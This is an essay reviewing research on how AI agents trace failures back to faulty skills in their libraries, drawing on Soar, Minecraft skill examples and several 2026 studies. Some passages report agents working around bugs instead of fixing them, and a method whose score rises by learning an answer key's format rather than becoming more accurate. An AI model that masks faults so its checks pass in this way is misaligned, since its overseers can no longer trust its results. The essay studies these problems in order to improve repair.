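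Suppose an old rule recommends cobblestone as fuel. Soar can learn a new rule that rejects cobblestone. The next time the agent needs fuel, both rules apply, the decision step takes the rejection into account, and the agent chooses something else. The old rule is still wrong, but it no longer determines the agent's choice. Laird demonstrated the method for knowledge about which action to choose, without changing Soar's basic design, and proposed extensions to other kinds of knowledge.

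This simplifies credit assignment because Soar has to find only the bad decision, not the rule responsible for it or the earlier mistake that produced that rule. Unlike the tree-chopping workaround, a new Soar rule can apply wherever the old one does, whatever the task. But the new rule's conditions may be too narrow. If the agent learned to reject cobblestone only while smelting iron, the old rule could still lead it to choose cobblestone when cooking meat.

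Soar also needs some way to learn that a decision was bad. In *Correcting and Extending Domain Knowledge Using Outside Guidance*, Laird and colleagues (1990) used outside guidance to do this in a task where a robot arm with a camera moved real blocks. The system used chunking to turn the guidance into new knowledge that could correct or extend what it already had. Such guidance is about a particular choice, so it is more specific than a pass-or-fail result for the whole task.

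Libraries of code skills have no equivalent of Soar's decision step. When `smeltIron` calls `gatherFuel`, a newer skill cannot overrule the call. Skills written in prose, which an agent reads together, are closer to Soar. If someone adds an instruction never to burn cobblestone, the model will have both it and the faulty instruction in its context. But Soar has a fixed procedure for combining conflicting preferences, while a language model may follow either instruction and may choose differently on the next run.

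## Whether agents trace failures to the earlier skill

Suspecting the newest code first is usually the better strategy, but it is harder for an agent to shift its suspicion to earlier code when the evidence points there. The most direct test of whether agents do this is a November 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, in which coding agents wrote control programs for simulated robots and revised them after failures. The study covers nine tasks, 631 experimental configurations and about 28,000 simulated runs.

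### What the agent needs to see

Chen and colleagues compared several kinds of report to find out which leads an agent to the real cause of a failure. In each round, a program ran in four training scenes, software turned the recordings into a written report, and a new Claude Opus 5 session read the report and edited the program. The session received a summary of past attempts and the exact edits, but had no other memory of earlier sessions. The researchers started from the same initial programs for each kind of report and allowed up to five rounds of edits.

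The least detailed report contained only the outcome and any error message. A per-episode report added the state of the scene at the start and the end. A per-motion report described each movement of the robot. A per-skill report described every step of the program and the values it returned, including steps that involve no movement, such as finding an object in a camera image. The table gives the success rate in ten scenes the agent had never seen.

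| Task | No report (initial program) | Outcome only | Per episode | Per motion | Per skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool Hanging | 0% | 15% | 7% | 45% | 90% |
| Syringe Packing | 0% | 45% | 90% | 55% | 50% |
| Gear Meshing | 0% | 0% | 10% | 80% | 70% |
| USB-C Insertion | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Cable Routing | 17% | 33% | 17% | 0% | 27% |
| All five tasks | 3% | 19% | 25% | 36% | 52% |

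In Tool Hanging, the robot has to hang a wrench on a hook by its ring. With the per-episode report, the agent repeatedly blamed the final reaching step and rewrote it, but the hand missed because an earlier step had misjudged where the ring was. The success rate reached only 7%, compared with 90% when the agent had a report on each skill.

Two extracts from the reports help explain the gap. One per-episode report shows that the ring ended about 40 cm from the hook and that the wrench lay on the table at the start and end. It names only the step where the program stopped, which was a reaching step. For another episode, the per-skill entry for closing the gripper shows that the jaws closed 12 cm from the wrench's center and that the wrench never moved with the hand.

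The per-motion report lists only steps that move something, so the bad ring estimate never appears in it. The agent can still notice the error once it causes a wrong movement, which probably explains the 45%.

Syringe Packing showed the opposite result, with the per-episode report reaching 90% and the per-skill report only 50%. In this task the robot has to drop two syringes through a hole in a box, and a syringe lying across the hole shows fairly directly what went wrong. The two scores aren't quite comparable, because Chen and colleagues scored some of the per-skill runs under an older rule that counted each episode once instead of scoring the two syringes separately. Still, the result suggests that a detailed trace adds little when the final state already shows the cause.

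Longer reports did not generally work better. One version kept the entries for each skill and their numbers but left out plain statements, such as that the wrench never moved with the hand. It was nearly as long as the full per-skill report but reached 11% overall, less than a report of the outcome alone. So recording the state after every skill may not be enough if the agent has to work out what the numbers mean.

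The size of these effects is uncertain. In a separate comparison of models, Opus 5's Tool Hanging score had a standard deviation of 19 to 33 points across five runs. An 83-point gap is convincing given that much variation, but the 10-point gap between the per-motion and per-skill reports on Gear Meshing is not.

Chen and colleagues also counted how many skills back agents went from the skill where the failure appeared before making an edit. Agents went further back when reports were more detailed or organized by skill. Going further back is an improvement only if the fault is in the earlier skill.

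The agents' instructions may have encouraged them to blame the last step. Every editing session included the advice that if all episodes fail in the same way at the same step, "that node is the problem". When a program stopped with an error, the report also contained an instruction to fix the step that raised it first. All the report types came with this advice, so the comparison between them is still valid, but it doesn't show how often agents would fixate on the last step without the advice.

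### The same report, different repairs

In the model comparison, every model had the human experts' scripts, the full per-skill report and two rounds of edits. Four settings that started at nearly the same level ended far apart:

| Model | First program | After two rounds | Median lines changed per edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, extra-high effort | 45% | 74% | 113 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44% | 64% | 196 |
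| GPT-6 Astra | 43% | 48% | 63 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45% | 46% | 27 |

Nearly all of Opus 5's gain came from two tasks. Its success rate rose from 22% to 60% on Tool Hanging and from 0% to 100% on USB-C Insertion. GPT-6 Astra never succeeded at Tool Hanging and rose from 15% to 30% on USB-C Insertion.

More thinking doesn't explain the difference. DeepSeek V4 used the most thinking tokens, a median of 69,200 per feedback round, and gained 6 points. The size of the edits tracked the gains better, with a rank correlation of 0.69 across ten settings. GPT-6 Sol was an exception, gaining 20 points with small edits, all of them on USB-C Insertion. Ten settings is a small sample, and three of them are effectively the same model, because Opus 5 did about as much thinking on "high" as on "low".

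These scores show which models repaired their programs, but not why the others failed. A model that failed may have blamed the wrong step, or it may have found the right one and been unable to fix it. Chen and colleagues conclude only that writing a plausible program and repairing it are different abilities.

Tracing also becomes more important as a program improves. Between the first program and the second round of edits, the share of failures that showed up in perception fell from 11% to 7% and the share in reaching fell from 9% to 5%, while the share in placing the object rose from 31% to 39%. Most placement failures raise no error, so the agent has to work backward from a misplaced object.

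### Patching what is already there

Another experiment tested what agents do with an inherited structure. On seven tasks, agents first wrote programs that could read exact positions from the simulator, then had to convert them to use cameras and continue improving them. The programs averaged 12.0 steps at the switch and 12.7 at the end, while programs that had used cameras from the start ended with 16.1. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that agents patch an inherited structure more than they reorganize it.

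Converting the programs worked well if their structure was sound. On a needle-threading task, the converted programs reached 86%, compared with 2% for those that had used cameras throughout. On a kitchen task, the converted programs did worse, reaching 33% compared with 62%.

In one kitchen run, the program picked up a pot by pinching a narrow tab on its handle. This worked 90% to 100% of the time with exact positions, but after the switch away from exact positions, success fell to between 0% and 30%, and eventually to 0%. The agent repeatedly and correctly identified the tab grasp as the cause, but changed the reaching and retrying steps instead of choosing a different grasp.

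A gear-meshing run got stuck in a similar way. The inherited program looked for small pegs with the front camera, where each peg took up only two or three usable pixels. The overhead camera would have given about 18. The agent spent later rounds trying to improve peg detection while still using the front camera.

The instructions again favored this behavior. The conversion prompt required the agent to preserve the program's structure, and the general advice was to prefer the smallest change that addressed the failure. But in pilot runs, agents kept building on their last edit even after being told that it had made things worse. Chen and colleagues therefore added a rule to their main experiments that automatically restores the earlier program after such an edit.

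### Earlier in the sequence, or lower in the call graph

A step can run earlier in the sequence without being lower in the call graph. In Tool Hanging, the step that located the ring ran first and passed its estimate to the reaching step, but neither step called the other. In the example library, `gatherFuel` is both earlier and lower, because `smeltIron` calls it and it finishes before the furnace starts.

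An agent can work back through a list of steps one entry at a time. But a call to `smeltIron` may appear as a single entry that doesn't show the call to `gatherFuel` inside it. A report on each top-level step would then lead the agent only as far as `smeltIron`, unless the trace also recorded the calls within each skill.

The robot agents also faced an easier decision than an agent with a long-lived library. They mostly edited copies of skills inside a single program, so a change could not break any other caller. The faulty step in Tool Hanging also had no long record of success that would have made agents less likely to suspect it. The experiment is good evidence that agents can trace an error back through a sequence if they see intermediate results in a useful form. Whether they would suspect a trusted skill that many other skills call remains untested.

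### Filing the lesson in the wrong library

Misplaced blame can also affect later tasks if the agent stores the wrong lesson. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *DRIVE* for an agent that works on websites. DRIVE has one library of written advice about what to do and another of programs that click and type. After a failure, a language model judges whether the task could have succeeded with the same intention but different clicks. If so, DRIVE stores a corrected program; otherwise, it stores advice.

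Without any stored skills, the agent failed 81 of 150 sampled tasks. Two people read the logs and labeled 47 of the failures as reasoning errors and 34 as interaction errors. The model's labels matched theirs on 56 failures, or 69.1%, which is modest because labeling every failure a reasoning error would have matched 58%.

The model wrongly attributed 14 of the 34 interaction errors (41%) to reasoning, but only 11 of the 47 reasoning errors (23%) to interaction. In a typical case, the agent didn't handle a pop-up and then tried a series of implausible alternatives. The model identified those attempts as the cause, rather than the unhandled pop-up.

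Liu and colleagues then built skills from the failures using different sets of labels and compared the results:

| Source of the labels | Success rate | Tasks solved out of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 54.0% | 81 |
| Language model | 49.3% | 74 |
| Random | 46.7% | 70 |
| No skills from failures | 46.0% | 69 |
| The model's labels, reversed | 44.7% | 67 |

Random labels gained one task and human labels gained twelve, so nearly all the benefit seems to depend on sending each failure to the right library. Reversed labels lost only two tasks, too few to show that blaming the wrong library does harm. The failures appear to come from the same 150 tasks used for the comparison, so the gains may not carry over to new tasks. The agent also ran on GPT-4.1, which is now an old model.

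DRIVE sorts failures into two categories by the kind of mistake, not by level in the call graph, so a failure it labels "interaction" could come from a program the agent just wrote or one it has used for weeks.

### Showing that a stored skill caused the failure

A log alone can rarely prove that a stored skill caused a failure, because the agent might have failed without it. In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) therefore compared runs that differed only in the written skill available to the agent, with the same task, verifier, model, agent software and starting files. If the run with the skill failed and a run with no skill or a similar skill passed, they treated the skill as a suspected cause.

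They used Claude Opus 4.6 on two benchmarks, with 84 and 490 tasks. For each skill supplied with a benchmark, they added up to five similar ones from public websites, which raised the number of possible comparisons from 826 to 20,664. Their runs produced 665 candidate cases. After removing duplicates, cases with too little evidence and cases where the verifier seemed to be at fault, they confirmed 307. The task failed in 125 of these. In the other 182 it passed, but token use and running time both rose, and at least one of them more than doubled.

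Only two of the 125 failures came from a skill that didn't apply to the task. In 86, the skill was relevant but led the agent to get a required part of the work wrong, leave it out, or run out of time. One task asked for net exports as a percentage of GDP. With the suspect skill, the agent divided net exports by GDP but didn't multiply by 100, so its values were 100 times too small. It included that step in the matched run.

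This design gives much stronger evidence than a single failed log, though chance can still produce a misleading result. Suppose a task succeeds 80% of the time whichever skill the agent has. A pair of runs will then show a failure with the suspect skill and a success without it 16% of the time (0.2 × 0.8). Dong and colleagues checked each case by hand, but repeating each pair several times would be a better safeguard. In 87 of the 125 failures, the successful run used another skill. Those cases show only that the suspect skill did worse than an alternative, not that the agent would have succeeded with no skill.

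Dong and colleagues also built SkillTriage, a tool that uses GPT-5.5 to identify how a skill caused the problem. Taking the majority of three attempts, it matched the human label exactly for 111 of the 125 failures (88.8%) and 132 of the 182 costly runs (72.5%). However, SkillTriage starts with a matched pair in which people have already confirmed that a skill was at fault, so its accuracy is little evidence of how well a model could decide whether a skill was to blame.

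The same comparison takes more work with a code skill that other skills call. Removing `gatherFuel` would break `smeltIron`, so the agent would need a working replacement to compare it with.

### Naming the responsible step in a log

The agent often has only the log of one failed run. Since 2025, researchers have tested how well models can find the mistake in such a log, mostly with the Who&When benchmark. According to *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025), the benchmark contains 184 failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, and three experts agreed on the agent and the action responsible for each failure.

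In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026), a model must identify the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. Naming the right agent is easier than naming the right step, because one agent may act many times in the same log.

*FALAT* (2026) describes a method that searches through the dependencies between steps. In June 2026, its best results were:

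| Logs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Automatically generated systems | 68.0% | 46.0% |
| Hand-crafted system | 73.0% | 29.1% |

Larger models did not reliably do better on their own. Even with a method designed for this task, models misidentify the exact step more often than they get it right.

The benchmark itself may explain part of the low scores. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure can have several reasonable explanations, and that the scores were low largely because the benchmark accepted only one. When experts provided several perspectives, modern models gave answers much like theirs. According to *DeFA* (2026), Who&When Pro, a newer and larger benchmark, has several acceptable answers for some of its logs. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that Who&When Pro contains cues that can give away the answer without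 any real comparison between steps.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found that 45% of the failures in the hand-crafted logs ended when a content filter crashed the run, after which the surrounding software produced a final answer that no agent had written. In those cases, the fault may not lie with any agent, so I would put little weight on the 29.1%.

Their most useful finding for skill libraries comes from a close reading of 95 failed runs from Who&When and another collection. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. This fits the robot experiments, where the models often had the evidence they needed but still didn't make the right repair.

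### The missing test

No published experiment seems to have planted a known fault in a low-level skill from an agent's library and recorded which skill the agent blamed. The repair records from Programmatic Skill Networks come from faults that arose naturally, so there is no independently known cause to check them against.

Some experiments partly test whether agents trace failures to an earlier skill. *BT-Agent* (2026) made a robot's skill calls fail on purpose, with some falsely reporting success, but it tested whether agents check the outcome, not where they place the blame. *POIROT* (2026) measures blame for known faults, but among the agents in a team rather than the skills in a library.

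The closest match is *BuggyMLE* (2026), which planted bugs in machine-learning projects and had agents repair them. In one project with ten bugs, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, repeatedly rewrote the main program as a self-contained script and left the faulty library modules alone. It happened to bypass one bug and fixed none. Like the tree-chopping workaround, but on a larger scale, the new code left the underlying faults in place.

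In another project, the only bug added random noise to the final predictions without affecting the validation score. The model's score was 0.005 below a reference value, and it treated that gap as the bug, adjusting an unrelated setting for 43 turns. A version trained by reinforcement learning inspected the faulty file directly, so training may be able to change the habit. These individual examples come from a small model and don't show how often a leading agent would make the same mistake.

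The missing experiment on skill libraries would be fairly simple. Researchers could plant the cobblestone line in `gatherFuel`, let an agent build several skills on top of it, and record which skill the agent edits first after each failure. They would also need a second library in which `gatherFuel` is correct and the newest composite skill contains the fault, because an agent that always blamed the lowest skill would get a perfect score on the first.

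## Methods that trace a failure back to a stored skill

An agent that decides for itself what to edit may keep editing the step where a failure appeared. Researchers have therefore built systems with a fixed procedure for choosing what to edit. Programmatic Skill Networks, from January 2026, is the most similar to the example library, because its skills are functions that call one another.

### Passing blame down the call trace

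Programmatic Skill Networks keeps a call trace of every task. If a task fails, the system looks for the fault before it edits any code.

The search starts with the skill at the top of the trace. A language model receives that skill's code, the feedback from the failed task, and information about the skills it called. In their published prompt, Shi and colleagues instruct the model to decide whether the problem lies in this skill or in one below it. The model can propose changes to the skill. It can also write a complaint about any skill below it that ran, with a weight from 0 to 1 for that skill's share of the responsibility. The system then repeats the process for each skill that received a complaint, using the complaint as the new feedback.

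For the missing pickaxe, the model would start with `craftIronPickaxe`. If it detects that `smeltIron` returned without ingots, it writes a complaint about `smeltIron`. When it examines `smeltIron`, it may detect that `gatherFuel` finished with no fuel in the inventory and pass the complaint down to `gatherFuel`. It reads the cobblestone line only when it reaches `gatherFuel`.

The search stops when the model no longer finds fault with the skills below. If it decides that `smeltIron` used the furnace wrongly, it never examines `gatherFuel`. If the model passed the complaint to the right skill 90% of the time at each level, it would reach a fault two levels down 81% of the time and one four levels down 66% of the time.

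The system edits skills in the opposite order, from the bottom up, starting with `gatherFuel`, then `smeltIron`, then `craftIronPickaxe`. Each edit produces a short report, which the model receives when it edits the caller, so it can adapt the caller to the repaired skill. This should reduce the need for workarounds but doesn't rule them out, as the `ensureFuel` repair showed.

### What the repair results measure

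The agent made a diamond tool in all six runs with this repair process and in none of the three runs without it. If repair made no difference, the six successes would all fall in the runs with repair by chance only once in 84 times. The agent made wooden, stone and iron tools in every run, with or without repair, so the repairs seem to matter mainly for the longest chains of skills.

This comparison removes all repair of stored skills, so it shows that editing them helps, but not that the system found the right skill to edit. A version that edited randomly chosen skills from the trace would have been a better control.

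The share of repairs that changed more than one skill was 56.9% with GPT-5-mini and 80.8% with the weaker Qwen3-Coder-Next. This measures only how widely the system edits, so it doesn't settle the question either. Shi and colleagues interpret the wider repairs as a sign that a noisier signal has to pass through more layers to reach the same fault, but a weaker model may also blame more skills than it should.

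Shi and colleagues tested diagnosis more directly by replaying stored prompts for eight cases in which they knew the right answer. In three invented cases, the agent used a pickaxe too weak for the block. Without a reminder of which pickaxe can mine which block, GPT-5-mini still gave the right diagnosis 98% of the time, while Qwen3-Coder-Next was right 67% of the time on the invented cases. These cases test whether the model knows what went wrong in Minecraft, and are much weaker evidence that it can tell which of several nested skills is at fault.

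The system can recover from a wrong diagnosis because it applies a repair, runs the task again, and makes a new diagnosis if the task still fails. In one example, the model attributed a missing block of obsidian to lava when the real cause was a weak pickaxe. A repair based on that diagnosis would fail, and the next attempt would produce new evidence. This loop is good at rejecting repairs that don't work, but it can't reject a workaround, because the search ends once the task passes.

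### Protecting skills with a good record

Editing widely can damage skills that were fine. To limit this, the system gives each skill a value V, which is its success rate minus a penalty for uncertainty. The penalty shrinks as the skill runs more often. The chance that the system will edit a skill after a failure is

P(edit) = 0.9 × σ(5 × (0.6 − V)) + 0.1

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

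| Value of the skill (V) | Chance of an edit |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 89% |
| 0.6 | 55% |
| 0.9 | 26% |
| 1.0 | 21% |

The final 0.1 keeps every skill open to repair. Since V cannot exceed 1, the chance in practice never falls below about 21%.

When Shi and colleagues removed this rule, the system kept editing settled skills after the skills above them failed, and the results swung back and forth. With the rule, the overall success rate was higher and steadier. They call the settled skills "converged", meaning their performance had stopped changing. They didn't check that those skills were correct, so some of the edits may have been justified.

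The rule also delays the repair of a false-positive skill with a good record. The invented fault in `gatherFuel` causes a visible failure on 9% of runs, so after many runs V would be about 0.9. Even if the model diagnoses every failure correctly, the system would then edit `gatherFuel` after only about one failure in four, so the repair would take about 42 runs on average instead of 11.

The new composite that just failed has a poor record. If its value is 0.2 and the system decides independently whether to edit each skill, there is a 66% chance that it will edit the composite and leave `gatherFuel` alone. If that edit successfully works around the fault, failures become rarer, the value of `gatherFuel` rises, and the system becomes even less likely to repair it.

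Masked runs could do further harm because the system adjusts its description of what each skill should achieve based on the states it observed when the skill succeeded or failed. If it counts a run in which leftover coal hid the cobblestone as a success, it may learn that `gatherFuel` can finish without collecting any fuel.

### Comparing passing and failing runs

When an agent reads a written skill, no call trace shows which instructions it followed. SkillMorph (Ge et al., October 2026) therefore looks first for suspicious actions, which appear in the log, and then for the text that led to them.

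The agent attempts each task three times with the same skills. A language model condenses the log of each attempt into a series of actions, with the state before and after each one, so that the system can recognize the same action in different attempts.

The system then decides whether each run counts against an action or in its favor. A failed run counts against every action in it. For a passing run, a language model looks at a few steps before and after each action to judge whether the action caused an error that the agent later fixed. If it did, the run counts against that action. Otherwise, the run counts in the action's favor.

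This recovers some of the evidence that a pass hides. That evidence matters because an agent that fixes the result of a bad instruction in one run may fail to fix it in a later one. But the model looks for an unresolved error or a failed check, so it would probably miss a mistake that left neither, such as collecting cobblestone with plenty of coal already in the inventory.

From the second round of edits onward, SkillMorph also adjusts each count for how it has changed since the last round. If the count was N_old and is now N_new, the system multiplies it by

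2 × (N_new + 1) / (N_new + N_old + 2).

The system multiplies the new count by 0.67 if the number of runs against an action falls from three to one, and by 1.33 if it rises from one to three. Problems that an earlier edit seems to be fixing therefore move down the list, while new or growing ones move up.

Finally, SkillMorph adds the adjusted counts over all tasks and ranks the actions with the Ochiai formula. Runs against an action take the place of its failing runs, and runs in its favor take the place of its passing runs. The total F is the number of runs that counted against at least one action. Suppose the agent runs five tasks three times each, five of the 15 runs fail, and the passing runs contain no errors. With invented counts from a first round, the scores might be:

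| Action | Failed runs | Passing runs | Suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens a second database connection | 4 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Reads a file | 5 | 10 | 0.58 |
| Retries a download | 1 | 0 | 0.45 |

The agent reads a file in every run, whether the run fails or passes. The download appears in only one run, which failed. Pooling the tasks favors actions that go wrong repeatedly over actions peculiar to one task.

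Another language-model agent receives the ten most suspicious actions and looks for the text responsible for each. It checks which skills and files the original agent had consulted when it took the action, then narrows the search to particular lines. It must also explain how those lines, or something missing from them, could have led to the action.

### Two failures from one reference file

Ge and colleagues illustrate the process with `mcp-builder`, a written skill for building servers that let AI models use an application's functions as tools. Its main instructions refer to a separate file on writing such servers in Node.js, a system for running JavaScript.

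In one task, the agent built a document search server that imported a document through one database connection and searched for it through another. Because the database existed only in memory, each connection had its own copy, so the search found no table of documents. The server passed 11 of 13 checks.

In another task, the agent built a server for managing notes. It tested the server and then shut it down with a termination signal, so it never found out whether the server would stop by itself when its input closed. The server didn't stop, and it passed 16 of 17 checks.

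In both failed runs, the agent had read the Node.js file before it took the suspicious action. That file had no rule about sharing an in-memory connection or cleaning up when input ends. The main instructions also recommended a testing tool without offering an alternative. The two failures look unrelated, and an agent that examined only one could easily have treated it as a coding slip.

SkillMorph added the missing rules and checks to the Node.js file and added a testing procedure to the main instructions. The agent then passed every check on both tasks. On a third task that SkillMorph had not used for the repair, the agent repeated both failures with the original skill but avoided them with the revised one.

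The fault here was an omission, so searching the file for false statements would have found nothing.

### How much the search for the text adds

Ge and colleagues ran the main test on 49 software-engineering skills with ten tasks each. They revised each skill using five of its tasks, tested it on the other five, and then swapped the two groups. They also removed parts of SkillMorph one at a time.

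| Version | Successful runs | Tasks solved in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original skills | 75.4% | 68.0% |
| Full SkillMorph | 92.2% | 88.4% |
| Only one run of each task per round | 87.7% | 84.9% |
| No history of earlier rounds | 89.9% | 85.3% |
| No search for the responsible text | 87.4% | 82.2% |

In the version without the search, the model still received the suspicious actions but had to revise the skills directly. This version kept about 71% of the gain in successful runs, so the search accounts for less than a third of the benefit. The search may matter more when guidance is spread over many files. On CannBot, a system of 12 coordinated skills for writing code for AI chips, the original skills solved 7 of 15 tasks in all three runs. Full SkillMorph solved 14, and the version without the search solved 9.

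SkillMorph also did less damage than the competing methods. It made 9 of the 490 tasks less reliable, compared with 36 for CAP-Evolve, which had the best overall score of the four competitors. This is consistent with the idea that more accurate targeting leaves sound instructions intact, but SkillMorph's review of proposed edits before applying them may also have helped. The experiments didn't test a version that chose actions without the suspicion score, so how much the score contributes is unclear.

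### Presence and responsibility

Counting runs can mislead if a skill often appears in runs that fail for some other reason. Suppose an agent opens a troubleshooting guide only on hard tasks. The guide will appear in many failed runs even if it makes success more likely.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Agent's Skill Should Change?*, reduce this problem by comparing four runs of the same question with the same skills. The runs are equally hard, so any difference in outcome must come from what the agents did or from chance. They write that "presence is not responsibility". In one example, a first agent searches for evidence and a second answers the question. The second agent answered "not mentioned" in three of the four runs, but the difference that mattered was in the first agent's search query, so the method wrote a new search skill for the first agent.

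They also planted harmful skills in the agents' libraries. Their method gave every planted skill a negative score and returned the team's performance to its level with a clean library, a gain of 6.3 points. MASkills, an earlier method that scores each run by itself, misjudged two of the planted skills and ended below its starting score. This experiment is close to the missing test for skill libraries, but the planted skills were written instructions for individual agents, with no chain of calls between the harmful skill and the failure.

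The comparison also works only if the four runs differ. If there is no coal near the agent, `gatherFuel` will fail in all four.

Failures in different skills can help trace a fault to a tool they share. *SkillSmith* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a table-reading tool that picks the wrong column when a table has merged headers. If a system can edit only skills, it may add a separate workaround to each of three skills that use the tool. SkillSmith instead uses the Ochiai formula to rank skills and tools in a single list, then runs further checks on the top suspects. It labels a fault "shared" if one component contributes to failures in at least two different skills, which should lead it to make one repair instead of three workarounds.

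When Wei and colleagues stopped SkillSmith from changing tools, its average score on WildClawBench, a set of long tasks with many tools, fell from 41.4 to 34.6. Faulty tools may not explain the whole drop, because moving instructions from skills into tools also frees space in the model's context.

### Six diagnoses, two of which forbid an edit

Sometimes the right response to a failure is to leave the library unchanged, and *GRAPHSKILLAA* (Shang, Ge and Guo, September 2026) makes this an explicit option. The system stores written rules in a graph. Each rule has separate fields for when to use it, how to use it and what to avoid. Links between rules record relationships, such as that one rule must come before another.

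One model, the student, answers questions and lists the rules and links it used. If an answer is wrong, a second model, the teacher, compares the run with correct answers to similar questions. It looks for the earliest visible error and chooses one of six diagnoses:

| Diagnosis | Permitted edit |
|---|---|
| No rule covers what the task needs | Add a rule and link it to an existing one |
| A suitable rule exists, but the student didn't use it | Extend the field on when to use it |
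| The student used a rule or link that is wrong | Replace the harmful part |
| The student used the right rule, but a step, limit or link is missing | Add what is missing |
| The rules are right, but the student didn't follow them | None |
| The evidence doesn't show which part is at fault | None |

One rule required the student to answer in the singular even if the clue used plural words. For a clue about agreements at Utrecht, Ghent and Versailles, the student answered "Treaty", but the answer key had "treaties". The teacher identified the rule as harmful and proposed answering in the plural when the clue refers to several things.

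In another case, the student answered "Operation Desert Shield" and the answer key had "Desert Shield". The student was working with a rule to drop words repeated from the clue but failed to follow it. GraphSkillAA made no changes, whereas a system that edited after every failure might have rewritten a correct rule.

These examples suggest that some of what the system counts as faults are mismatches with the answer key's format. In the final tests, the scoring marked "Manuel Noriega" wrong because the key had only "Noriega". A method that treats the key as the truth can improve its score by learning the key's formatting, without becoming more accurate.

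### What happens when the blame is random

Shang and colleagues also ran the control missing from the Minecraft experiments. After the teacher chose which part of the graph to edit, they replaced its choice with a randomly chosen part of the same type. For example, if the teacher wanted to change how one rule worked, the edit went to the same field of a different rule. The models, starting graph, kinds of edit allowed and later checks stayed the same.

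They ran each version three times with GPT-5.6-sol as both student and teacher. The table shows average accuracy on questions that the system had not used for its edits:

| Type of question | Before editing | Random targets | Diagnosed targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia with search results | 76.2% | 78.3% | 81.5% |
| Research-level mathematics | 51.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% |
| Scanned documents | 88.2% | 89.7% | 91.2% |

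Choosing the part to edit at random lowered scores on the three tests by 3.2, 6.0 and 1.5 percentage points. This is the most direct evidence from any of these systems that choosing the right part to edit improves the repair. The 1.5-point drop is only three questions out of 200, and the two versions' ranges overlap on that test. The drops on the other two tests are larger than the spread between runs.

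Random edits always improved on the starting library, achieving 40% to 61% of the full gain. One reason is that GraphSkillAA retests its edits and discards those that don't help. Another may be that the student reads the entire graph before each answer, so useful advice can help even if it is in the wrong rule. Placement matters more in code, where moving the cobblestone repair from `gatherFuel` to an unrelated function would not help with the furnace.

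Assigning blame correctly mattered more in the DRIVE experiment, where random labels removed nearly all the benefit. A wrong label in that experiment changed the kind of lesson the system stored, while in Shang and colleagues' test it mostly changed where the lesson went.

They also replaced the six diagnoses with general summaries of what had gone wrong. Averaged over two student models and the three types of question, accuracy fell by 8.3 points, although a 28.2-point drop in one mathematics setting accounts for much of that. GPT-5.6-sol's final accuracy was lower than before editing on all three tests. So edits based on a specific diagnosis but made in the wrong place did better than edits based on a general summary.

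### What each method needs and costs

The three main methods rely on different records, and each has a price.

| | Programmatic Skill Networks | SkillMorph | GraphSkillAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of what happened | Call trace with states | Log of actions and files opened | Student's own list of rules used |
| Runs needed | One failed task | Three runs of each of several tasks | One run of each of 468 to 800 questions |
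| What decides success | The game state and a critic | Tests and other automatic checks | An answer key |
| Reported cost | About 107,000 tokens per task, 3.5 times Voyager's use | 49 to 127 minutes per round | 2.1 to 3.9 times the tokens of SkillOpt, a simpler text-editing method |

The resources these methods use aren't directly comparable, but none of the amounts is obviously prohibitive. Programmatic Skill Networks spent about $1.76 to reach a diamond tool. SkillMorph used three rounds for each software-engineering skill and five for CannBot. On the software tasks, each round took about 20 minutes to run the agent and 29 minutes to analyze the logs, find the responsible text and revise it. GraphSkillAA's figure excludes the resources used to produce its starting skill document, which comes from SkillOpt.

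The need for repeated runs may be a bigger obstacle than their cost. A software task can start again from the same files, but an agent in a continuing Minecraft world, or one that has just sent an email, can't easily restore the earlier state and run the task twice more. A call trace is more practical in those cases, since one failure is enough to begin the search. For skills that an agent reads together, a method can either infer responsibility from the agent's actions, as SkillMorph does, or trust the model's account of what it used. GraphSkillAA checks that the rules the student lists exist and match the student's explanation, but this can't prove that those rules produced the answer.

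All three methods also need a reliable verifier. In the invented example, the second database connection appeared in four of five failed runs. If the verifier mistakenly passes two of those four, and nobody notices an error in them, the connection's suspicion score falls from 0.80 to 0.52. The retried download, which appeared in only one failed run, rises from 0.45 to 0.58 and now has the highest score.

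A mistaken pass has different effects in the other two systems. In Programmatic Skill Networks, it doesn't trigger a repair, and it improves the faulty skill's record, so the system is less likely to edit that skill after the next failure. In GraphSkillAA, the teacher may use the mistaken pass as an example of correct behavior when it diagnoses a similar question.

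## Repairing a shared skill without breaking its callers

By the time an agent traces a failure to a primitive skill, other skills may depend on the mistake, so correcting it can break working code.

### Three callers that rely on a mistake

Suppose the agent has a primitive skill called `takeIngots`, which takes a given number of iron ingots from a storage chest and raises an error if the chest runs out. Its loop stops one step early, so a request for four ingots produces three. Each time a new caller came up one short, the agent added one to the request instead of looking inside `takeIngots`. Three callers now work because the extra ingot they request makes up for the one the loop misses.

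If the agent corrects the loop and changes nothing else, all three callers request one ingot too many:

| Caller | Ingots it needs | Ingots it requests | What happens after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| `craftShield` | 1 | 2 | A spare ingot stays in the inventory |
| `craftBucket` | 3 | 4 | The skill stops with an error if the chest holds only three |
| `payPartner` | 5 | 6 | The skill hands all six to another player |

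The shield skill does no harm. The bucket skill fails visibly, but only when the chest holds exactly three ingots. The payment skill loses an ingot on every run without raising an error.

The agent could fix `takeIngots` and its callers together, lowering each request by one, and then retest every dependent. In a private library this is usually the best choice, because the agent controls all the code. But it has to find every caller and work out which extra ingots compensate for the fault, which is hard because a skill might request a spare ingot on purpose and its code would look the same. A comment beside each workaround, like the one SymPy's developers left about NumPy, would let the agent distinguish the two.

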